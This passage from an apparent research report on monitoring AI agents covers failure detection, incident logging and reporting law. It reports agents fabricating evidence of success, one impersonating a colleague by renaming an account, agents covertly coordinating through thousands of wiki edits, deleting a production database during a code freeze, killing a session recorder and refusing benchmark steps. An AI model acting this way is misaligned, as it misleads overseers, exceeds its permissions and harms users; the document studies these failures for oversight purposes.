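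The same Mistral model did no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.43. It called 99% of the runs failures. Success depended on the final state of a database that the model couldn't see. This result comes from one fairly small model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a study of a related benchmark in which five judge models, prompted in five ways, never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

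### Whether the objection applies to TRAVERSE

The last-step rule should do badly on TRAVERSE because the annotators marked the first wrong decision, which typically comes well before the end of the run, rather than the point where the agent gave up. Naagarajan and Streif didn't test their rules on TRAVERSE, but their best positional rule was right only 5% of the time on another set of software runs. So the judges' 27% and 32%, though low, probably reflect some real reading of the logs.

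Always guessing the same step can still do comparatively well when mistakes are spread across many steps. Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, also has labelled mistakes that are spread out. On one half of it, always naming the second step was right 26% of the time, slightly more than the best result in the benchmark's original paper. In TRAVERSE, this kind of guess would work best on the biology runs. Half of their first mistakes fall within the first three steps, and always naming the most common of those steps would be right in at least 18% of the runs. Rahman and colleagues write that no fixed guess succeeds, but they don't report a score for one, which they could calculate from the labels alone.

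Another, possibly more serious, objection to TRAVERSE is that the step a judge marks may not be where the run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 107 failed software runs by two agents and restarted the agent from many intermediate points to estimate its chance of success from each. They then had four leading judges mark the first mistake using TRAVERSE's instructions. In 66% of cases the chance of success didn't drop at the marked step, and the judges named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers.

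Restarting from the point identified with these measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting from the step a judge chose didn't help. Shen and colleagues tested the judges' answers, not the human labels in TRAVERSE, so the result doesn't show that those labels are wrong. But it suggests that even a correctly identified first mistake may be a poor place to restart. For example, an agent might misread a file at step 4 in a way that makes a bad edit at step 10 almost certain. An annotator may reasonably mark the edit as the first mistake, but the agent's chances fell at step 4, and restarting just before step 10 would probably produce the same edit.

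### Why most alerts are false

In a working product most runs succeed, and this changes what an alert is worth. Suppose 5% of runs fail, and a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 10% of good runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 fail and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 good runs. Only 40 of its 135 alerts, or about 30%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the failures and $f$ of the good runs, then

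$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Catching every failure ($r$ = 100%) raises precision only to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises it to 81%. If only 1% of runs fail, the original detector's precision drops to about 7%.

Naagarajan and Streif made the same calculation for a version of their detector that also uses the text of the run and tool errors. About 25% of its alerts would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The share would be lower for GPT-5.5 as a judge of software runs, at about 7% if 5% of runs contained a mistake and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed as they were on TRAVERSE.

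An alert that is usually wrong can still save reviewers work. Someone who reads the 135 flagged runs in the first example finds 40 failures, while someone who reads 135 runs chosen at random finds about seven. But a detector that automatically stopped every flagged run would stop 95 good runs along with the 40 bad ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such detectors to decide which runs people should review first.

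Checking repeatedly during a run makes false alarms more likely because the detector has more chances to be wrong. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good run with 20 checks has an 18% chance of at least one. A false-alarm rate measured once per finished run therefore doesn't apply to a detector that checks every few steps.

### Detecting a failure in time

Several of these methods depend on information that exists only at the end of a run, so a detector working during the run can't use them as they are. Pathak and colleagues use the run's total length and duration. The judges on TRAVERSE could read the whole log, including the error messages that a mistake caused later.

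There is often time to intervene before a failing run ends. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compared failed software runs with successful runs of the same task and recorded when each failed run first left the part of the program that the successful run had worked on. The median departure came around 20 steps before the failed run ended. This comparison requires a successful run of the same task, which a company rarely has when it gives an agent new work. Departing from one successful route also doesn't prove that the agent has gone wrong.

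Waiting for the agent to report trouble is risky. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents usually kept working after an error had made success impossible. In 26% of failed runs, the agent invented evidence of success, starting at about the point where recovery became impossible.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and could predict failure better than chance from the first round of a run. There may have been no breakdown to detect that early, so the classifiers are more likely detecting that the task is too hard for the agent. This is useful for saving money, but it doesn't predict when a capable agent will get stuck.

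### Whether stopping early pays

The clearest benefit of stopping a run early is that it uses fewer tokens. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a system that prompted the agent's own model at each turn to judge whether the task was still feasible, and stopped the run if the answer was no. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest rate of wrongly stopped runs (6.6%). On short search tasks the savings were close to zero, because the runs ended before the model judged the task infeasible.

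Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 40 of 100 runs would fail at a cost of $2 each. Halving the cost of those failures saves $40. If doing so also loses three successes, the company comes out ahead only if a success is worth less than about $13, or if it can cheaply run those three tasks again.

Ruan and colleagues' system lets the user decide in advance what share of successful runs to give up to save computation. It checks a run at several early rounds and adjusts the thresholds so that, for example, 90% of the runs that would have succeeded pass every check. With that target, it saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check, but it can still stop up to a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded.

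Restarting could recover some of these runs. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) treats stopping and retrying as one decision, since a failed attempt may contain useful work. It cites an analysis that classed 54.9% of failing runs as close to a process known to work. Choosing what to carry over is difficult because a new attempt that starts from nothing has to repeat the useful work, but keeping all the old files and notes may also keep the mistake. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, a well-chosen restart point helped, but finding it took many trial restarts, and repeating that search for every failed run would take a lot of computation.

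Correcting an agent without restarting it works only some of the time. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that watches coding agents and sends them instructions when they misbehave. In the recovered runs the team examined, the most common problem was an endless loop (39%). When agents didn't recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the instructions (37%). Similarly, in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, most desktop agents still failed after the researchers told them where their mistake was.

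Agents that stop too soon need the opposite intervention. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a check that lets an agent finish only if the log contains evidence that the work is complete. In 66 runs with incomplete work, the check led the agent to a successful recovery step in 18, and 17 of those then finished properly. It never forced the agent to continue in another 66 runs where the work was already done. The tasks and tools were artificial, and most incomplete runs still weren't rescued. But this kind of check suits silent omissions well, since the agent has usually done no damage and can carry on.

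Damage is harder to reverse. Liu and colleagues propose running their verifier every few steps and returning the agent to the state before the error, but they tested only the verifier. Such a system would need regular copies of the files and databases the agent can change. It could restore an overwritten sales report but couldn't recall an email to a supplier, so irreversible actions need a check before the agent takes them.

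## Recording incidents in deployed agents

No detector catches every breakdown, and some damage is permanent, so a company that uses agents also needs a record of what went wrong. An incident is an event serious enough to record, classify and review. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or because a safeguard worked. Severity is how bad the consequences were, or could have been. These terms are harder to apply to an agent that overwrote a file, restored it and finished its task than to a plane crash.

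### When a breakdown counts as an incident

Published definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm has to occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. Suppose the agent repairing the sales report overwrites the table of orders and then restores it from a backup. Under the OECD's definition, this is at most a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, but the AI Incident Database could include it.

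A company needs its own rule, and the sensible one is to classify each breakdown by what it damaged, whether or not the task succeeded. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment caused an incident even though it passed. The overwritten table is a near miss, because the next table may have no backup. A loop that wasted an hour overnight is neither, and belongs in the ordinary statistics on breakdowns unless it exceeds a limit the company set in advance, such as $100 of computing, a missed deadline or a third occurrence in a week. If the company sets the limit afterwards, a reviewer who already knows the run succeeded will be tempted to excuse the breakdown.

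Severity ratings need similar care. Rabanser and colleagues had an AI judge rate each rule violation as low, medium or high, and gave each task the rating of its worst violation. A run with ten minor violations therefore scores the same as a run with one. Ratings based only on actual damage also underrate near misses. The overwritten table, for example, looks minor only because the backup worked. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur. A company could similarly rate each event twice, once for the actual damage and once for the worst plausible damage.

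A fault that disrupts 500 runs could be counted as one incident or 500, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. The safest practice is to make one record for each cause, with the number of runs affected, when the first began, and when the last ended.

### Four cases from deployed agents

The best-known case is probably from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write in *The Agent Incident Registry* that this reportedly happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Rabanser and colleagues write that internal assessments had found the agent capable. Entries in the registry contain published evidence and labels, not the agents' logs. A reader can learn that data were lost, but not whether the agent misunderstood the freeze or mistook the live database for a test copy, two errors that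 would need different fixes.

A business's accounts can also miss an agent's strangest behavior. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*, the shop's net value fell as the agent repeatedly mispriced goods and lost money on tungsten cubes. The agent also made up a Venmo payment account. On 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent many messages to security staff. That episode may have cost almost nothing, so an owner couldn't have detected it from the shop's net value, though most owners would want to know about it before leaving the agent in charge for another month.

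The Claude Code case from spring 2026 is more useful for deciding what to record, because Anthropic published the causes and dates. Users complained for six weeks that the coding tool had got worse. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate product changes and reported that it had resolved all three by 20 April.

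The models were not at fault. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of one of the changes. From 26 March, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. An agent that keeps losing its earlier reasoning is likely to repeat work, so this fault in the scaffold could have produced loops that looked like a weakness in the model.

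Anthropic immediately confirmed that its API, the service through which other programs use its models, was unaffected, so a benchmark run through the API would have shown no change. An automated test of Claude Code would probably have missed this bug too, because a test that runs without a break never leaves a session idle for an hour.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. An average hides this kind of fault well. Suppose 5% of sessions sit idle for an hour, and a bug cuts the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls only from 80% to 79%, which could easily be chance. Comparing sessions by software version and idle time would reveal the 20-point drop, but only if the logs contain both.

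In the fourth case, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that researchers found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, a German programming wiki. The agents made the edits in May and June 2026, apparently to coordinate with one another, and the edits went undetected until late August. A score for the agents' assigned tasks wouldn't normally cover what they wrote on an outside website.

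OpenAI acknowledged the episode only after weeks of silence, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks. The late-August date may therefore mark only when outsiders found out. An incident record should include separate dates for when the event began, when the company detected it and when it told anyone else.

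### What a usable log holds

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information investigators need to find the cause of an incident. The table applies the paper's main items to the case of the overwritten orders table. The last row adds permissions and human interventions.

| What the log contains | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Instructions and other inputs | Whether anyone had told the agent which tables it could change |
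| The model's written reasoning | Whether the agent treated the live table as a copy |
| Tool calls and their exact results | Which command overwrote the table, and whether it returned a warning |
| Timestamps | How long the table was wrong, and who may have used it in the meantime |
| Versions and settings of the model, scaffold and tools | Whether the problem began with an update |
| The state of the database before and after | What the agent changed, and whether the backup restored all of it |
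| Permissions and human interventions | Who gave the agent write access, and whether a person or the agent restored the table |

The last row is easy to neglect. If a person restored the table and the log doesn't show it, the agent appears to have recovered on its own. Anyone estimating recovery rates from such logs would credit the agent with repairs that its users made.

Written reasoning is useful, but as Ezell and colleagues themselves warn, it can mislead because a model's stated reasons don't always match how it reached its decision. Tool results and saved states are better evidence of what happened, but they may also have gaps. For example, the log of the current browser session may not include something a user or an agent agreed to in an earlier one.

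Version records have to cover combinations of changes, not only single ones. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An investigator couldn't reconstruct such a combination from a log that names only the model. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a history of changes to training and scaffolds, and recording settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can try to reproduce the incident.

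How long to keep logs depends on how long problems take to surface. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, records of the wiki edits from May and June would have been deleted by the end of July, about a month before outsiders noticed them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it if someone opens an investigation, and starting with a longer period for agents that can spend money or do other risky work.

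### Reviewing an incident without blame

After an incident, reliability engineers usually write a blameless review. They avoid blaming individuals because people who fear punishment tend to leave out the details that would explain the failure. The reviewers first use the logs to assemble a timeline of what happened, who noticed, what they tried and when normal service returned. They then work out why each decision seemed reasonable given what the person making it knew. The review ends with specific repairs, each with an owner and a due date.

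Reviewers who conclude that "the model made a mistake" end the inquiry too soon, as do those who blame a careless employee. Ezell and colleagues propose looking for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and scaffold. Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular job, such as an unclear request or excessive access. Cognitive errors are visible faults in the agent's behaviour, which they divide into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They use "cognitive" as an analytical label and don't assume that agents think like people.

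The overwritten table incident might involve all three. The agent misunderstood which table was live, the shop owner had given it permission to change both, and the scaffold didn't require confirmation before a destructive command. Retraining the model to recognise live tables would be slow and uncertain. The owner could remove the permission in a minute, and a confirmation step would also protect against other mistakes.

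These explanations are hypotheses until someone tests them. A reviewer can restore a copy of the database, run the same version of the agent several times with the extra permission and several times without it, and compare the results. One successful rerun is weak evidence because results vary between runs.

### The seven-step method for reading logs

A review starts from a known incident, but many breakdowns leave no complaint behind. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe how to search a large collection of logs for a pattern. The steps are:

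1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore them, partly by reading a sample by hand.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals.
5. Build a scanner, which is any automated method for finding those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against reliable labels.
7. Analyse the results statistically.

In one worked example, an agent scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security challenges. The researchers read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent sometimes declined to perform important steps or stopped halfway. They first searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. A researcher labelled a sample by hand to check the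 model's labels. If refusals explain much of the low score, training the agent on more security problems may not help.

The method works well for stalls and loops. A company might want to find out whether its overnight runs waste time, and its signal could be 30 minutes in which the agent passes no new test and reads no new file. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling runs that came close to their step limits and successes that took suspiciously few steps. They also advise checking runs that the scanner did not flag, because checking only the alerts can't show how many cases it missed.

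Two of the researchers' choices need changing when the goal is to find breakdowns. In their example, they removed incomplete runs from the database. That may be reasonable when studying refusals, but a search for stalls should include a run that someone cancelled after three idle hours. They also suggest that a scanner can save money by stopping at the first match, but it can then find only when a breakdown started, not when it ended or whether the agent recovered. They avoided this shortcut in their example because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

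### What public registries can show

Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They gathered 602 candidates from sources such as security advisories, news reports and court records, then merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source that the curators could retrieve and a supporting quotation. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

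| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempted attacks in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerabilities that researchers or companies disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm. This figure mostly reflects how many security researchers published demonstrations and how many journalists reported accidents, so it doesn't measure the share of agent failures, or of agents, that cause harm. Kumar and colleagues make this point and don't use the registry to estimate failure rates.

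Among the registry's records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems include actual harm, compared with 8% of those involving assistants. Autonomy may make agents more dangerous, but the two figures aren't a fair comparison because the autonomous group contains far more real-world failures and fewer laboratory demonstrations.

The row for failures without an attacker is the closest to the breakdowns covered in this report. Only five of its 92 records involve no actual harm, probably because near misses rarely become public, though they are presumably much more common than accidents. Stalls that only waste a few hours are even less likely to reach a newspaper or a security advisory.

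Those 92 records also show a gap in testing. InjecAgent, a widely used security test, has 1,054 cases, all triggered by an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database without being attacked.

### Reporting duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the largest AI models and for systems in high-risk uses. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Hennis writes that the European Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

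For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

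The main rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Under the Parliament's timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A coding agent that repairs a shop's sales report would probably fall outside both groups, so even then these rules wouldn't require the shop to keep a log.

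California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by the model. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition.

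### Whether these laws would catch a harmless stall

A stall, such as an agent repeating the same search all night, is not in itself a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It includes indirect harm, so a stall could still qualify through its consequences. If an agent that monitors patients stopped checking their readings and someone died, the death could make the event reportable, even if the stall looked ordinary in the log.

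California's deception clause is the only part of either definition that clearly covers an event that causes no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. One of the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied killed the process recording its own session, but stopping a recording to free memory isn't necessarily deception, and nothing suggests that it made a catastrophe more likely.

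The wiki episode shows how unclear the European threshold can be. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, although Hennis argues that the event doesn't obviously meet the legal definition. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages is hard to describe as serious damage to property. The Commission hasn't said when it received the report or which provision OpenAI filed it under.

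Hennis suggests that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed in 2025, helps explain the filing. The code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. It also mentions near misses three times, while the Act never mentions them. Companies that sign the code have to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and may also have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after one. But these provisions concern very large-scale risks, so they wouldn't cover a coding agent that wasted a night.

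The Commission has begun to ask for more than individual reports. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The totals will mean little unless both companies count incidents in the same way.

Extending mandatory incident reporting to ordinary stalls would be a mistake. If agents made a million runs a day and 1% of them stalled, regulators would receive 10,000 reports daily, almost none worth reading. Some researchers want reporting to cover every incident and near miss, and one argument for this is that events that look trivial alone may add up to serious harm. But if companies agreed on what counts as a stall, regular totals, such as hours lost to breakdowns per thousand hours of agent work, would reveal the same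 pattern as individual reports with much less work.

### The costs of keeping and sharing logs

Text takes up far less storage space than screenshots or copies of databases. A run in the original Vending-Bench used about 25 million tokens, or about 100 megabytes at roughly four characters per token, and much of that is probably the same history sent to the model again with each message. A company could save screenshots and database copies only before risky actions, which would also give it the copies it needs to undo damage.

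Privacy is a more serious problem. Logs may contain customers' names, emails and medical details. Removing the names may not be enough, because researchers have shown that attackers can identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Sidhu and colleagues point out that collecting less personal data also makes it harder to trace what happened.

A company can avoid much of this conflict for stalls and exact loops. It could delete the full text after 30 days but keep the times, tool names, software versions and fingerprints of each call for a year. Matching fingerprints would still reveal repeated calls, and the times would reveal long gaps. This reduced log would miss loops in which the agent changes its wording, and it couldn't show why an agent got stuck. The fingerprints also need protection, since someone could guess a short entry, such as a customer number, and check whether its fingerprint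 matches.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs private, since a full log can reveal an agent's standing instructions and the design of its scaffold. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators secure access to the rest when the severity justifies it. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company stores none of their data by default. In those cases the AI company may have nothing to hand over, and the only log may be one the customer kept.

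Under-reporting is the hardest problem to measure. Companies have little incentive to publish their own failures, and public databases depend largely on what journalists and researchers happen to find. One security website, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. Without those 75 records, the share with actual harm would have been 31% instead of 24%, with no change in how agents behaved.

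Automatic monitoring inside companies has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company therefore needs to give users an easy way to report that an agent has become slow, forgetful or repetitive, and to link each complaint to the log of the run. It should also look for clusters of complaints among users with the same software version or similar sessions, even when the overall success rate hasn't changed.

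## Whether the final outcome is enough

Most breakdowns never become incidents, so a company has to decide whether they matter when the job gets done anyway. Kirgis and colleagues make the fullest case that final outcomes aren't enough. They defend log analysis in general. Applied to time-resolved reporting, which covers how an agent performed at each point in a run, their case rests on four premises:

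1. Runs with equal scores can have different histories.
2. The history predicts costs, harm or later failures that the score doesn't.
3. Evaluators can measure the history well enough.
4. What they learn is worth the cost.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Equal scores, different histories

Three businesses can each earn 2,000 dollars in different ways, and studies of real runs show that successful runs commonly include problems along the way. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, recorded 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions in which agents operated phone apps. They compared each step with a map of the app's screens and found a detour or loop in 51% of the successful runs. Of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering from detours. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026)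 reports errors in 36.9% of successful research runs. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined 1,136 successful coding runs and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent succeeded through blind retries, missing checks or similarly weak work.

These percentages probably differ so much because the thresholds are different. One wrong tap can count as a detour, while a run counts as a Lucky Pass only if its overall score is low. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor recovery may be partly a selection effect, since a model that seldom leaves the right path may do so only on the hardest screens.

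Some ties like these are the benchmark's fault, and better tests would give the runs different scores. A third of the Lucky Passes (41 of 122), for example, were incomplete repairs that passed because the tests had gaps. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent might find, and their study of τ-Bench Airline suggests that designers may need the logs to find out what to fix.

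The researchers began with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks that stronger agents failed relatively often. Two AI judges read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, then the researchers checked each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were flawed. Nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the mean pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that agents passed all five attempts at a flawed task only about 1.6% of the time, so half the benchmark measured almost nothing about their ability. However, the judges' instructions covered only failed runs, so the search could not find flaws that raised scores, and 40.0% may be too high.

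The fixed benchmark can still give similar scores to models that behave differently. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund. This comparison covers only two models and a small set of tasks. Evaluators could test resistance to pressure separately, but they would first have to know it was worth testing.

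The study is good evidence for reading logs, but only part of it concerns timing. Whether an answer key is faulty doesn't depend on when the agent encounters it. Order matters for persuasion, because a violation counts only if it follows the customer's pressure, but it makes no difference whether the agent gave in after two messages or twenty. The study also didn't require anyone to measure a stall.

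### What a breakdown predicts

Another objection is that if an agent succeeds, even by an unexpected shortcut, evaluators have no reason to dictate how. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this treats a benchmark as a job to be completed, when it is a test meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. A lucky success may not be repeated after a small change in the scaffold or the environment. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether a run's history predicts anything.

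Mid-run breakdowns clearly matter for efficiency, even when the run succeeds. Each bout of blind retrying wasted 11.4 steps in Lucky Passes, compared with 2.7 in the best runs. But total tokens or hours, which are also aggregate scores, would expose much of this waste too.

The case for looking beyond the final outcome is stronger for harm, since some agents destroyed data in runs that they passed. Failed runs can leave damage too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with no code copied and the account still renamed. An agent that gave up immediately would also have failed, but it would not have changed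 anyone's account.

No published study seems to have directly tested whether an agent that breaks down during a successful run is more likely to fail the next time.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a link between short tests and longer jobs. Wang, Wen and colleagues use a model in which a run is healthy, contains an unrepaired error or has failed for good. If $h_t$ is the share of runs that are healthy after step $t$, and $e_t$ the share that contain an unrepaired error, then

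$$h_{t+1}=(1-q)\,h_t+r\,e_t,\qquad e_{t+1}=q\,h_t+(1-r-b)\,e_t$$

where $q$ is the chance of a new error, $r$ the chance of repairing it and $b$ the chance that it becomes fatal. With their illustrative values of $q=0.03$ and $b=0.05$, take one agent that never repairs errors ($r=0$) and another that repairs them a quarter of the time ($r=0.25$). After 10 steps, about 95% of the first agent's runs and 97% of the second's have avoided fatal failure. After 100 steps, the figures are about 11% and 64%. A short test would hardly separate the two agents by score, but its logs would contain repairs by only one of them.

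The nearest evidence from real agents is about what happens later in the same run. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) had 22 models attempt each of 108 tasks three times, and compared each model's successful and failed runs on the same task. Failed runs strayed further from the set of tools that most successful runs used. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. But successful and failed runs did not measurably differ in the first half, so this sign of failure appears only later in a run. Lee estimates that restarting the worst third of runs at the three-quarter point would raise their success rate by 8.8 points.

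Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, are more sceptical about early warnings. In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine attempts out of ten and another in only one. A rule that ignores the logs and predicts failure for every attempt at the harder task gets an AUROC of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, although it can't tell which attempts at either task will fail. When they held the model and task fixed, predictors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55. Predictors did better later in runs and on weaker models. Among 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest but below 0.5 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, a run's history will be least useful for predicting failures by the strongest agents, which companies most want to leave unattended.

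Counting flaws isn't reliable either. GPT-4o failed more often than any other model that Sahoo and colleagues tested, yet only 4.1% of its successes were Lucky Passes, compared with 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 77.3% of its runs. GPT-4o may have solved mainly easier tasks, which would leave fewer chances for messy work. In the research runs, gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but rarer errors, such as missed checks, were more strongly associated with failure.

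The missing test would take fairly little work, because public collections already contain repeated attempts by the same agents at the same tasks. Researchers could pick one successful attempt at each task, note whether it contained a loop or long stall, and compare the success rates of the remaining attempts between tasks with and without such a breakdown. If each attempt starts afresh, a breakdown in one can't cause a failure in another, so it could only be a sign that the task is near the limit of what the agent can do. The record of a run would then be most useful to an evaluator with a single run per task, and would add much less if the evaluator already knew that the agent passes nine times in ten.

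### Measuring the path without dictating it

Anthropic and Google, which both build agents, warn against grading an agent on the steps it takes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. Sahoo and colleagues scored each run against other successful runs of the same task, so an original approach could look like poor work. Of the 122 Lucky Passes, 15 were valid but unusual solutions.

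This is a good reason not to mark agents down for taking an unexpected route, but it is a weaker objection to describing what happened. Reporting that an agent earned nothing for 60 days doesn't assume there was only one way to earn money. Some requirements also apply whichever route the agent takes. Anthropic's own example of a customer-service test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and took no more than ten turns.

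Anthropic also doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the logs. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive scaffold.

Reading logs at scale usually requires AI judges, which may make the same kinds of errors as the agents they review. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, but their own results are mixed. Measured against their manual labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 9 sound ones, while GPT-5 found 23 and flagged 12 sound ones.

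A team at Amazon that had checked the same benchmark also disagreed with some of the manual labels. The team agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks and Sonnet on 40, so Sonnet did about as well as a second group of people. This may overstate how well Sonnet did, though, because Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after they had the judges' answers.

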